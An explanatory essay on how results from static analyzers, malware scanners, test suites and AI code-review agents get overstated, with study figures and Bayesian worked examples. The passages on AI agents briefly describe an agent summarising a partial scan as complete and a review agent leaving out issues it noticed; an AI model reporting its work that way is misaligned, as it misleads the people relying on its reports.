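# Over-reliance on Partial Automated Analysis Results and the Overstatement of Tool Outputs

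## What automated checks report and how a report gets overstated

Programmers, security analysts and AI systems use programs to inspect code and files for problems. Each program looks only for specified things in specified material, but people often pass on its results as a verdict, a broad judgement about the whole object such as "this code is secure" or "this file is safe". Overstatement means saying or acting on more than the check established, and over-reliance means relying on a tool more than its accuracy and scope justify.

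In this invented example, a company keeps the code of its web shop in a repository of 400 source files. Before a release, a developer runs a static analyzer, a program that examines code for defects without running it. The analyzer fails to parse 60 files, meaning it cannot work out their structure, and applies no rules to them. It logs these failures, then prints "0 findings" and ends with a success status. The developer writes "scan came back with 0 findings" in the team chat. The team lead turns this into "passed the security scan" on the release checklist, and the manager who approves the release tells a customer that the code is secure.

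The developer's sentence is true, but the run showed only that none of the analyzer's rules matched anything in 340 files.

According to Semgrep, a company that makes a static analyzer of the same name, parsing errors usually affect only a particular rule, file or language. The analyzer also stops trying to run a rule on a file after repeated timeouts, and it skips files above a size limit that users can set. A degraded run is one that skips or fails on part of its material but still ends with a success status.

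### What the checks take in and return

A static analyzer takes in source code. The *static code analyzer* definition from NIST, the US standards institute, also includes compiled code. The simplest analyzers match patterns, such as a call to a function that programmers often misuse. More complex ones trace data through the program, for example from a web form to a database query, to see whether a stranger's input can reach the query unfiltered. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) describes this range of techniques and uses the common name for analyzers aimed at security flaws, static application security testing (SAST) tools. Static analyzers return a list of warnings, each typically giving the name of a weakness and a location in the code, sometimes with an explanation and a suggested fix.

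No analyzer can be right about every program, because static analysis is in general an undecidable problem, as Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Bug Finders*. The tools therefore approximate, so they miss some real defects and report some that do not exist.

Malware scanners check files for signs of malicious software in several ways. One is signature matching, which compares a file with stored patterns from known malware. The narrowest form is a hash lookup, in which the scanner computes a short fingerprint of the file's bytes, called a hash, and searches for it in a list. *File hash signatures*, a page from the open-source scanner ClamAV, explains that such a signature stops matching as soon as one byte of the file changes. The page includes a sample run with only one signature in the database, and the summary reads "Known viruses: 1" and "Infected files: 1". With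 that database, the scanner would report zero infections for practically any other file, including other malware.

A sandbox runs a file in a controlled environment and records what it does. VirusTotal is a website that runs files in sandboxes and also passes each submitted file to many companies' scanners. VirusTotal's *How it works* puts the number of scanners and blocklisting services at over 70. The report on a file gives the number of scanners that flagged it, the number that checked it, and each scanner's result.

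File inspectors report only a file's type. The standard one on Linux is the *file* command. According to its manual page, *file(1)*, the program runs three groups of tests in order, prints the type from the first test that succeeds, and by default reads at most one megabyte of the file. The manual describes a file labelled "text" as "probably safe to read on an ASCII terminal". "Safe" here means that the file contains only printing characters and a few common control characters, so a script that deletes a user's documents also counts as text.

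A test suite runs a program on a chosen set of inputs, compares the results with what the test writers expected, and reports passes and failures. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs but "never to show their ...". The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists exceptions that Dijkstra allowed. A passing test does settle the matter for the input it tried, and if a function accepts only a few possible inputs, one can test them all. Usually, though, some inputs go untested. The essay gives the example of a function that returns the element before a given value in a list and breaks when that value comes first. If no test puts the value first, the suite passes and the bug remains.

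### Findings, coverage and error rates

A finding is one problem that a check reports. Semgrep, a rule-based analyzer, generates a finding when a rule matches a piece of code. A clean result is a run that reports no findings. However, people often look at a filtered list. By default, Semgrep's web page shows only "priority" findings, which are security findings of high or critical severity and high confidence that the company's AI feature has not judged to be likely false alarms. The page can therefore be empty even when the run reported many findings.

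Coverage is the share of the relevant material that the check actually examined. In the web shop case it is 340 out of 400 files, or 85%. That figure treats all files alike. If the 60 unparsed files happen to contain the payment code, 85% is a flattering number. (Delaitre and colleagues use "coverage" for something else, the range of weakness types that a tool can detect.)

Recall is the share of real problems that a check finds. If code contains 20 flaws and an analyzer reports 12 of them, the analyzer's recall is 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of problem-free items that a check flags. A scanner that flags 10 of 1,000 harmless files has a false alarm rate of 1%.

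These two rates differ from coverage. A careful reader can work out coverage from the log of a run, but not recall, because calculating recall requires the total number of real problems, which is what the user is trying to find out. Delaitre and colleagues explain that measuring recall requires code whose defects are already known, and that no such code exists for large, realistic software. An analyzer that finds nine flaws in ten can therefore print the same "0 findings" as one that finds one in ten, so miss rates have to be measured in separate experiments.

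### Four ways of widening a result

People widen results in four ways, and it is useful to keep them apart because each has a different remedy.

One way to overstate a result is to extend it to material that the check did not examine. *Example: "0 findings in the 340 files that parsed" becomes "0 findings in the repository".* Sometimes the tool's own output makes this almost unavoidable. openSUSE's *clamav-document-maxsize.patch* (2024) adds a warning to the ClamAV manual that when a file exceeds the size limit, the scanner stops at the limit and marks the file "OK". According to Arch Linux's *clamd.conf(5)*, the default limit is 100 megabytes and the alert for exceeded limits is off by default. The security firm Trail of Bits publishes *Semgrep Security Scan*, a set of instructions for AI agents (language models that call tools in several steps to carry out a task) that run Semgrep. The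 agent must list every rule set that failed or did not run and every file too large to open, because "a partial scan presented as a complete one is worse than no scan". That is perhaps too strong for a partial scan that finds a real flaw, since the scan was still useful, but it is hard to dispute for one that finds nothing.

Another overstatement is to extend the result to kinds of problem that the check did not look for. *Example: "no rule for database injection matched" becomes "no vulnerabilities".* *Static analysis for security*, from Black Duck, which sells such tools, notes that a tool will never find a problem if nobody has written a rule for it. For some problems, writing a rule may be impossible. Delaitre and colleagues put design weaknesses in this group, because recognising them takes context outside the tool's scope. Suppose the web shop lets any logged-in customer open any other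 customer's invoice. To see that this is wrong, one has to know who is supposed to read invoices. If the code does not contain that information, parsing all 400 files will not reveal the flaw.

The overstatement people find hardest to notice is the change from "not detected" to "absent", as when "no scanner flagged this file" becomes "this file contains no malware". The scanners did check the file for malware, but they may have missed it. VirusTotal marks an undetected file with a white tick in a green circle, and its page *What does the green circle with a white tick mark icon mean?* explains that the company avoids the words "clean" and "innocuous" because antivirus products flag maliciousness and do not certify that a file is good. However, VirusTotal's *Reports* lists "Clean site" among the possible results for a web address and defines it as "no malware detected". For files, the same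 page separates "undetected" from timeouts and file types the scanner cannot process. In both cases the scanner reached no result, so a reader who counts them as "undetected" also treats unexamined material as if it had been examined.

*The Curse of the False Positive*, by the antivirus testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, defines a missed detection as a case where the hypothesis "There is no malicious activity present" is "incorrectly confirmed". In standard statistical testing, a negative result fails to reject such a hypothesis but does not confirm it, so the definition overstates what a negative result shows. The conference paper *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018) lists the belief that a file without detections is safe among the common myths about the service.

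Finally, people treat an old result as if it were current, so "no detections on 3 March" becomes "no detections". The object can change after the check, as when a developer edits the code after the scan. Knowledge about an unchanged object can also change. Antivirus companies keep sending out new signatures, which is why a VirusTotal report carries a date and a button to analyse the file again. Forensics Wiki's *National Software Reference Library* gives the example of old versions of Adobe Flash, which people once thought good and now think bad because of known security holes.

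In the web shop case, the manager's sentence overstates the scan result in all four ways. It covers the 60 unparsed files and every kind of flaw that has no rule, and it depends on the rules having missed nothing. By the time the customer hears it, it may also cover code changed after the scan. Getting the 60 files to parse would fix only the first problem.

### Warnings can be overstated too

A flag from an automated check also establishes less than readers tend to assume. Some flags are false positives, which can occur when an analyzer cannot trace data through an outside component whose source code it does not have, according to *Static Code Analysis* by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP adds that it is difficult to prove that a reported issue is an actual vulnerability. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a weakness, which is a kind of defect, from a vulnerability,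 which is a specific flaw that an attacker can exploit. A reported weakness on line 88 therefore does not yet show that an attacker can break in through that line.

A malware scanner's flag does not prove that a file is malicious, though it is easy to report it as proof. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* warns that a file is not automatically bad because one or even five of 60 scanners flag it, and that a file none of them flag can still be malicious.

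People also read too much into correct flags. When an administrator turns on ClamAV's alert for oversized files, the scanner prints "FOUND" next to each one, the same word it prints for a virus. The openSUSE note tells users that this message does not imply infection.

The most harmful misreadings of tool output are about people. NIST maintains the National Software Reference Library, a collection of hashes of known software that forensic investigators use to sort the files on a seized computer. NIST's *NSRL Frequently Asked Questions* describes an investigator who finds a handful of files that set off "hacker file" alerts and asks whether the computer belongs to a hacker. NIST answers that someone outside NIST has probably labelled every file from certain hacking programs as malicious, including a few very common files that harmless software also uses, so a small number of alerts is very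 likely a set of false positives. The library itself lists files only as "known", not as good or bad. It includes encryption programs and steganography programs, which hide messages inside other files. Some people regard these programs as malicious, but many others use them lawfully. A hash lookup establishes only that a file matches a listed one. To conclude that the computer's owner is guilty, the investigator would also have to show that the file really belongs to the hacking program, that someone used it, that the use was criminal, and that the owner was the one who used it.

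### From the check to the decision

The result of an automated check goes from the tool's output to a reader, then into a report, and finally to a decision. Information about the result's limits can be lost at every stage.

In the web shop case, the check missed 60 files. The log recorded this, but the summary line read "0 findings", and the developer looked at the summary. People who work with automated aids tend to let the aid's cue replace their own search for information, which psychologists call automation bias. The result was then shortened to a chat message and later to a tick on a checklist, which was all the manager had to go on when making the decision.

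An AI agent can take over the middle of this path by running the analyzer, reading its output and writing the summary for a human who may never open the log. The Trail of Bits instructions list excuses that the agent must reject, including "Some scans failed, the run still finished".

Software can also act on a scan result without anyone reading the report. When Semgrep finds problems that count as blocking, it returns the exit code 1, a number that a program passes to the system when it ends. A company can set its pipeline to refuse the code change whenever that number appears. A single number is easy to automate, but it can't include details such as a remark about 60 files. Many of these pipeline scans are also "diff-aware", meaning they report only findings that stem from the change under review, so a change can pass even if there is an old flaw elsewhere in the repository.

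Limits left out early are hard to restore later. The manager could have asked how many files the analyzer had parsed, but nothing on the checklist gave a reason to.

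## What a clean scan leaves unchecked

In the web shop case, the log listed the 60 files the analyzer could not parse, so a careful reader could have found that gap. Most gaps are harder to find. A flaw appears in the results only if the analyzer reads the code that contains it, has a rule that describes it, connects the lines that together make it dangerous, finishes in time, and rates the finding highly enough for someone to look at it. If any step fails, the output is the same "0 findings".

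Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran three widely used analyzers on C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects. CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. Infer records the source files as a compiler processes them and then reasons about how the program uses memory. Semgrep matches patterns in the source code and needs no build. The researchers selected the projects on which a tool's score fell furthest from one year to another and examined the code, rules and logs to find out why. Because these are extreme cases, they show how the tools come to miss flaws but not how often each kind of miss occurs.

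### Where a flaw drops out

One case concerns a 2020 flaw in libxml2, a library for reading XML files. The developers' fix adds a call to *memset*, a C function that fills a block of memory with one value. Semgrep's rule set included a rule that flags every call to *memset*, so the fixed file should have produced a finding. It produced none, and the scan recorded syntax errors spanning the whole file. Because one of the simplest rules missed a line that matched it, the absence of other findings in that file means very little.

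Analyzers that follow a project's build depend on that build working. On one vulnerable version of Slurm, a job scheduler for computing clusters, Infer's 2024 release reported 298 warnings in the file that the developers later repaired, though none were on a line that the repair changed. The 2021 and 2026 releases reported nothing because they had captured no source files. CodeQL's 2021 release also had trouble with two projects that kept old compiled files in their repositories. Its build script called the compiler only when it found no compiled files, so it compiled nothing and ended successfully. CodeQL then stopped with an error about missing source code, which is better than returning an empty report.

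An analyzer can also read every line and have no rule for the flaw. The developers of Varnish, a program that caches web pages, fixed a 2019 vulnerability by making the code move forward by exactly the length of each line ending. Semgrep scanned the affected file without any diagnostic and reported nothing. The rules that Tang and colleagues inspected look for calls to risky functions, and none describes how a position should relate to a length. A 2020 fix to BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, added a check that refuses devices the user has not bonded with the computer. The two CodeQL authentication queries that the researchers inspected look for outside data reaching particular kinds of operation. The BlueZ flaw was a missing policy, much like the flaw in the web shop's invoices, so these queries had nothing to match.

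A rule can be on the list and still not work as described. In *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected 350 errors that the developers of three Java analyzers had confirmed and fixed. Of these, 80 were missed flaws and 270 were false alarms. In 101 of the 350, the analyzer did not handle some feature of the Java language or some library. In 21, the rule's specification was wrong.

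Flaws that stretch across several functions are a problem of their own. Nagios, a program that monitors networks, had such a flaw in 2018. When someone sent it a command like "#help" with no space after it, one variable kept the value null, an address that points to nothing, and the program handed this variable to a second function that tried to read from it. The CodeQL query set did not include a query for missing null checks, so the obvious remedy was to add one. Tang and colleagues tried this on an isolated copy of the functions, next to a deliberately planted error. The query found the planted error and none of the real ones. CodeQL's library assumes that pointers are valid by default and follows them only within a function, so the null value from the first function never reached the analysis of the second. A developer who added the query would then have seen null checks on the list of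 things covered, with this flaw still in the code. (The file also had 38 extraction warnings, so the data-flow limit may not be the only cause.)

A time limit can leave whole rules out of a scan's results. CodeQL's 2021 release took about a minute and a half each to scan the vulnerable and repaired versions of BlueZ, but the 2026 release had not finished after 12 hours. By then, 96 of its 98 queries had results, and the other two, which look for particular memory errors, were still working through the possible ranges of numbers. Rebuilding the databases and using a reduced set of queries eventually produced a result in about a minute. That run ended with a success status, even though extraction was only partial for 312 of its 464 extraction commands. Anyone who compared only the final statuses would therefore think the narrower run was the better one.

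Severity filters come last. In the Semgrep setup, 109 of the 170 rules had the lowest rating, "INFO", and only findings from the other 61 counted. This is reasonable if the ratings are right. *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation* (2022) compared ratings from the Java analyzer SpotBugs with the known severity of bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and found that SpotBugs had rated two critical and 20 high-severity bugs as low. A team that hides low-severity findings would not see those 22. However, the final security filter had nothing to remove in 68 of the 81 CodeQL results that Tang and colleagues examined closely, because the relevant files already had no findings.

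Users can widen some of these steps by switching on more rules or adding another tool, but many don't. *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Bennett, Hall and colleagues, 2024) surveyed developers who use security analyzers. Of the 164 who answered the questions on configuration, 54% kept the default rules, 59% used only one tool, and 40% did both. Among the 32 people with less than a year's experience, 26 kept the default rules. The percentages are rough, because nearly all respondents came through a paid survey service and the researchers discarded a fifth of the original respondents for claiming to use tools that do not exist. Still, for many users a clean scan means only that one tool's default rules found nothing.

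### The scores on 20,000 cases

To measure the tools' overall performance, Tang and colleagues assembled 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 repaired code snapshots for each year from 2016 to 2025. They ran seven setups on these snapshots: three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer and one configuration of Semgrep. A setup "flagged" a snapshot if it reported at least one qualifying finding in a chosen set of changed files. A good detector would flag the vulnerable snapshots but not the repaired ones.

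The first score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged snapshots that are vulnerable) with recall R (the share of vulnerable snapshots that the tool flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The seven setups had F1 scores between 0.066 and 0.478. Half of the snapshots are vulnerable, so a baseline program that flagged every one would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67. It would outscore all seven setups without helping the user tell which snapshots are vulnerable.

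The researchers therefore also computed AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable snapshot has more findings than a randomly chosen repaired one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives a score of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. All seven setups scored between 0.495 and 0.526.

CodeQL's F1 rose from 0.12 in the 2021 release to 0.29 in the 2026 release, but the newer release was no better at telling vulnerable snapshots from repaired ones. Its recall and false alarm rate both went from 7% to 21%, as it flagged 1,356 more vulnerable snapshots and 1,376 more repaired ones. Semgrep had the highest F1, but it flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable snapshots and 47.9% of the repaired ones, and nearly two thirds of its findings came from the *memset* rule. Infer's 2024 release was the only setup that separated the two groups even slightly, flagging 10% of the vulnerable snapshots and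 5% of the repaired ones. It did better than the 2026 release, so the newest version is not always the safest choice.

Of the 10,422 snapshots on which Semgrep reported no findings that counted, 5,274 (slightly more than half) were vulnerable.

The warnings may still be useful. A repaired file differs from the vulnerable one by perhaps a few lines, and it may contain other real defects that a tool is right to flag. The test is demanding because it checks whether the number of findings reveals one particular flaw, but people make the same inference when they take a clean scan as a sign that no such flaw is there.

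Even the recall figures are based on a lenient criterion, which counted any finding in the right files as a detection. For HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, the score changed three times for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability. The sample held one vulnerable and one repaired snapshot for each of two years. The 2021 release of CodeQL scored an F1 of 1 on the 2019 code and 0 on the 2023 code. But its alerts on the 2019 code were in a different file from the one that the developers repaired, so the 2019 score is also 0 if only alerts in the repaired file count. The 2024 release's apparent improvement to 0.67 on the 2023 code came from flagging a check for number overflow that appears in both snapshots, while the actual repair rejects an empty header elsewhere. The 2026 release flagged that check only in the repaired snapshot and scored 0.

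Among the selected cases, 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings touched a line that the repair changed. A finding elsewhere can still belong to the same flaw, since data travels between files, but most of these look incidental. A scan can therefore report findings and still miss the vulnerability. A developer who closes 17 harmless *memset* warnings clears the report without fixing the vulnerability.

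The scoring may make the tools look somewhat worse than they are. In 11 of the 20 Semgrep pairs that the researchers checked, the vulnerable and repaired snapshots were scored on entirely different files. One vulnerable version of MilkyTracker, a music editor, deletes an object and calls it four lines later. Semgrep has rules for this kind of error, but the file was not chosen for scanning. If many other pairs have the same problem, the scoring itself pushes AUROC towards 0.5. This is little reassurance for users of diff-aware scans, which also leave out files that a change did not touch.

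### Runs that succeeded without doing the work

Semgrep's success status did not distinguish complete scans from incomplete ones. All 20,000 runs ended with that status, including 113 that scanned no files. After the researchers excluded 256 snapshots with contradictory labels, 15,590 of the remaining 19,744 runs (78.96%) had at least one parser or timeout diagnostic. Partial parsing affected 13,150 runs, and rule timeouts affected 3,738.

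With Infer's 2021 release, 5,347 runs that at first captured no code ended up as successes with a score after recovery attempts. With the 2026 release, 4,120 did. Only 125 runs with the 2021 release and 786 with the 2026 release succeeded the first time without a warning about partial capture. One vulnerable snapshot of QEMU, a program that emulates computers, finished as a success with zero findings, even though Infer's original attempt had recorded zero source files and zero procedures and logged that there was nothing to analyse.

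Tang and colleagues kept such runs in the evaluation to avoid holding the newer releases to a stricter standard of completion. They note that a failure to capture code can therefore lower a tool's measured effectiveness. Some of Infer's misses reflect missing build files rather than weak analysis, so a team with a well-maintained build might get better results.

The Semgrep data do not show that complete runs would have found the missed flaws. In the 4,045 runs that scanned at least one file and had no diagnostics, Semgrep flagged 32% of the vulnerable snapshots and 32% of the repaired ones. In runs with both parsing problems and timeouts, it flagged about 78% and 79% respectively, probably because large files set off more warnings, parsing errors and timeouts. The AUROC was close to 0.5 in every group. Degraded runs are still worth repairing, since a rule cannot match code that the parser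 dropped, but repairing them removes only one of the reasons for a miss.

An updated tool can also miss a flaw that the old version caught. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, who ran 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Later versions missed 21 vulnerabilities that earlier versions had detected.

### Earlier measurements of recall

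Researchers have measured low recall for years, using different tools and ways of counting. Habib and Pradel tested static analyzers on the Java bugs in Defects4J, and the tools found only 4.5% of them, according to Cui and colleagues. Most bugs in such studies go undetected because no rule targets them or because recognising them requires knowing what the particular program is for. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) examined Java bugs that developers had fixed by changing one statement. SpotBugs located about 12% of them with all warnings switched on, including low-confidence ones, and it reported more than 200 million possible bugs.

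Detection rates are somewhat higher for security flaws, at least on some tests. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six analyzers on 27 C programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of them, and the lower figure comes from the most lenient way of counting a hit. Combining tools reduced the misses to between 30% and 69%, but flagged about 15 percentage points more functions. *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested seven free tools on 165 Java programs, each with one known vulnerability. Together, the seven tools missed 70.9%. They already had rules for many of these types of weakness, and Li and colleagues concluded that the tools' claimed coverage generally exceeds what they can detect.

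Tools tend to score much better on artificial flaws, which researchers plant in small test programs, than on real ones. Li and colleagues' seven tools did well on such programs, and Lipp and colleagues cite earlier work in which detection rates on artificial flaws were around 80%. Planted flaws usually sit in one instruction, while real ones depend on the surrounding code. Anyone comparing tools on vendors' figures should therefore ask what code the figures come from. Even on artificial code, scores are not always high. *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (2024) ran 1.5 million tests on synthetic Java code and found that missed flaws outnumbered false alarms. It also lists overpromising documentation among the tools' limitations.

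Tests that run the program also miss flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures, so it needs no rule for each kind of flaw. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) tested both kinds of tool on 112 known bugs in C and C++ programs. The best fuzzer, AFL++, found 37 of them in ten 48-hour trials per program, and the static analyzer CodeQL found 31. A fuzzer misses a flaw when it never generates the input that triggers it, so a run without failures still leaves some of the program's behavior untested.

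These percentages are not comparable, because the tools, the languages and the definition of a hit all differ, and the researchers could use only bugs that somebody had already found. The studies support only the weaker conclusion that, on real code, a single analyzer usually misses a large part of the known flaws, and often most of them. Hermann and colleagues offer one reason in their survey of 246 security analyzers from the research literature. The analyzers together cover 161 types of weakness, but most of them concentrate on a small set of well-known ones, such as injection flaws and memory errors.

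### Files that a scanner cannot judge

Malware scanners fail at similar points. A scanner has to recognise a file's format and unpack it before it can match anything, and it can read only encrypted bytes in a password-protected archive. If it can read the contents, it still needs a signature for them. Timeouts, unsupported file types and size limits leave more files not fully checked, and ClamAV can report an oversized file as "OK" without showing that it stopped early.

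The share of files a scanner skips is a poor estimate of the share of malware it skips, because people who write malware choose the size, format and packaging of their files. The libxml2 developers, by contrast, did not set out to make their code hard for Semgrep to analyze. Even if only one file in a thousand on a company's server exceeds the scanner's size limit, the share of malicious files above the limit could be far higher, because an attacker who knows the limit can easily make a file larger.

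### AI code reviewers

Software companies now also use AI agents to review code changes. An agent reads the proposed change, searches the rest of the repository and comments on possible problems. It does not work from a fixed list of rules, so it can in principle catch flaws that no rule describes.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how many bugs such agents find. They took bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and found the change that introduced each one. They gave the agent that change and the repository as it stood at the time, without saying that there was a bug. The agent wrote a ranked list of findings, and three language models voted on whether any matched the known bug. On 1,000 of these tasks from public repositories, the best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs within its top five findings.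 Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7%. These models date from July 2026 or earlier, and later ones probably do better.

Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before the change was merged, but 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The second group matters more to anyone who wants to replace human review, because human reviewers had missed those bugs. On 800 tasks from two large company repositories, detection fell by up to 25.5%. In those repositories, 22.8% of bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the public ones, and more of them required knowledge of the surrounding project.

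*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, reports a lower figure: several review agents together solved only about 40% of the tasks. Its scoring is stricter in that a review counts only if a second agent, working from the review's comments, can change the code so that it passes a test built from a human reviewer's complaint. In one example, the human reviewer wanted the length limit on a text field removed. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it, so its review failed. For someone who only wants to know whether a reviewer notices problems, Yang and colleagues' measure is more relevant.

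An AI review can miss a bug in a file that the agent opened. Across the six strongest models that Yang and colleagues analysed, 95.6% of runs opened the file that contained the bug, 80.2% commented on that file, and 56.2% identified the bug. Coverage figures for AI review can therefore mislead even when they are accurate, because an agent that read a file may not have checked it. The agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described what the condition was supposed to do. In another, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its standard of correctness and looked for errors elsewhere in the file.

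A stronger search still has a limited scope, and an AI reviewer's scope is harder to write down than an analyzer's. Anyone can read Semgrep's 170 rules and see whether one is missing. An agent's scope depends on the change it receives, the files it chooses to open, its prompt and the number of findings someone is willing to read. When Yang and colleagues asked for more comprehensive findings, most of the models caught more bugs at a similar cost. The default prompt had told them to report only what was important, so an empty review under that prompt could also mean that the agent had noticed something and left it out.

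People and agents also miss different things. Human reviewers had found half of the public bugs before the changes went in, and the best agent found 71.9%. Together they would have caught 82.1%. But the benchmark contains only bugs that someone eventually discovered, so even the combined figure leaves out undiscovered ones.

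## How far a scan result should change a judgement

A scanner that misses most flaws still provides some evidence when it finds none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. It uses the prior, p, which is the chance that a program has a flaw before anyone scans it; the recall, r, which is the share of flawed programs that the scanner flags; and the false alarm rate, f, which is the share of flawless programs that it flags.

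In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programs, 200 contain a flaw, so the prior, p, is 0.20. The analyzer's recall is 0.291, the combined recall of the seven Java analyzers that Li and colleagues tested, and its false alarm rate is 0.10. The prior and the false alarm rate are invented, so the results illustrate the method and do not describe any real product.

The analyzer flags about 58 of the 200 flawed programs and misses the other 142. It also flags 80 of the 800 sound programs, which leaves 720 with a clean result. Of the 862 clean results, 142 belong to flawed programs, or 16.5%. As a formula, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

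p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The chance that a program with a clean scan is flawed is the share of programs that are flawed and missed, divided by the share with a clean result. Here, the clean scan lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 16.5%. If the recall were 0.90, the chance would drop to 2.7%.

The chance that a flagged program is flawed is pr / [pr + (1 − p)f], which here is 58 out of 138, or about 42%. The warning changes the estimate much more than the clean result did, but it is still more likely to be false than true. The chance is much lower where flaws are rare. If only 2% of programs are flawed, a flagged one has a 5.6% chance of being flawed.

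We can judge the scan even though nobody knows p. A clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − r)/(1 − f), which here is 0.79, whatever the odds were before. A team that thought its code had a 60% chance of being flawed should lower that to 54% after a clean result, so it should still think the code is probably flawed.

### Partial scans and uninformative ones

If the analyzer examines only half the code, and flaws and false alarms are spread evenly, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f both halve. The chance of a flaw after a clean result is then 18.4%, less than two percentage points lower than before the scan. Skipping code weakens a good analyzer's clean result much more. With a recall of 0.90 on the code it examines, the chance of a flaw rises from 2.7% after a clean full scan to 12.6% after a clean half scan.

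In the web shop case, where the analyzer read 85% of the files, the same illustrative inputs give about 17%. If the 60 unparsed files hold the payment code, and a flaw would most likely be there, the true figure is closer to 20%.

A clean result should also barely change a judgement when the recall r and the false alarm rate f are nearly equal, because the factor (1 − r)/(1 − f) is then close to 1. Tang and colleagues found nearly equal rates for most of their setups. The table applies the formula to their measured rates, with the invented prior of 20%.

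| Scan | Recall | False alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative analyzer | 0.291 | 0.10 | 16.5% | 42% |
| Same analyzer, half the code | 0.146 | 0.05 | 18.4% | 42% |
| Strong analyzer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.7% | 69% |
| Strong analyzer, half the code | 0.45 | 0.05 | 12.6% | 69% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 0.207 | 0.213 | 20.1% | 19.5% |
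| Semgrep | 0.465 | 0.479 | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 0.102 | 0.051 | 19.1% | 33% |

For CodeQL and Semgrep, neither a warning nor a clean result changes the estimate by more than half a percentage point. Infer's 2024 release is more useful than its 10% recall suggests because its warnings are worth checking, although its clean results provide almost no information. These rates apply only to telling vulnerable code from its repaired version.

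The formula also gives a wrong result if someone enters the wrong score, such as F1 instead of recall. F1 combines recall with precision, and the 2026 release of CodeQL has an F1 of 0.29, which looks like the recall in the example. A reader who mistook it for recall and guessed a false alarm rate of 0.10 would get 16.5%, while the measured rates give 20.1%.

### Why several clean scanners are not independent evidence

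Suppose five analyzers, each with the illustrative rates, all report nothing. If they missed flaws independently, so that one tool missing a flawed program didn't make another more likely to miss it, the chance of a flaw would fall to about 7%. If the five tools were identical, the chance would stay at 16.5%, because the other four would only repeat the first one's result.

Real tools are only partly independent. They often fail for a shared reason, such as a password-protected archive that none of them can open or a flaw in a company's own access policy that no rule describes. "0 of 70 scanners flagged this file" is therefore much weaker evidence that the file is safe than 70 independent clean results would be.

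*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared tools that look for exposed credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in live web applications. Every tool missed 27 of the 194 credentials, which were found only through manual analysis. Only the AI model Claude Opus and a scanner called SecretSifter found another 79, and only Claude Opus found a further 16. Someone who ran every tool except those two could therefore have found at most 72 of the 194.

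A second tool helps most if it works differently from the first. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* found that fuzzers tend to catch the same flaws, with AFL++ alone finding 37 of the 43 that the fuzzers found between them. The static analyzers found 40 flaws, only 10 of which the fuzzers also found. If the two groups had missed flaws independently, one would expect both to miss about 44 of the study's 112 flaws. Both missed 39, so they complemented each other slightly better than that. Even so, a program that passed both kinds of check could still have contained any of those 39.

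*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) shows that a clean result from one method is weak evidence that another would find nothing. The study used static analysis, automated attacks on the running program and manual testing on six web applications. Only 12 of the 75 confirmed findings came from more than one method. Manual testing confirmed the most severe finding, a secret key written into the code that let an attacker forge any user's login token. No scanner had reported it as exploitable.

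Adding tools also has a drawback: the combined set flags more code, as it did in Lipp and colleagues' tests. A clean result from the whole set is then rarer and stronger evidence that the code has no flaw, but each warning may be weaker evidence that it has one.

### What a run of passing tests shows

Passing tests allow a different calculation, which needs no prior. If a program fails on a share q of its inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs all pass is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 300 randomly chosen inputs all pass, one can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on less than 1% of inputs, because 300 passes would happen less than 5% of the time if the failure rate were higher. The approximation is good once n is above about 30.

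The rule assumes that the inputs are independent random draws from those the program will receive in use, that the program stays the same, and that the tester notices every failure. Ordinary test suites break the first assumption because programmers choose the inputs, often overlooking the same cases they overlooked when writing the code. Running the same 300 tests ten times also doesn't count as 3,000 independent passes.

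Security is a harder case, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A program that fails on one input in a billion would almost certainly pass 300 random tests, but an attacker who has read the code could work out the failing input and use it.

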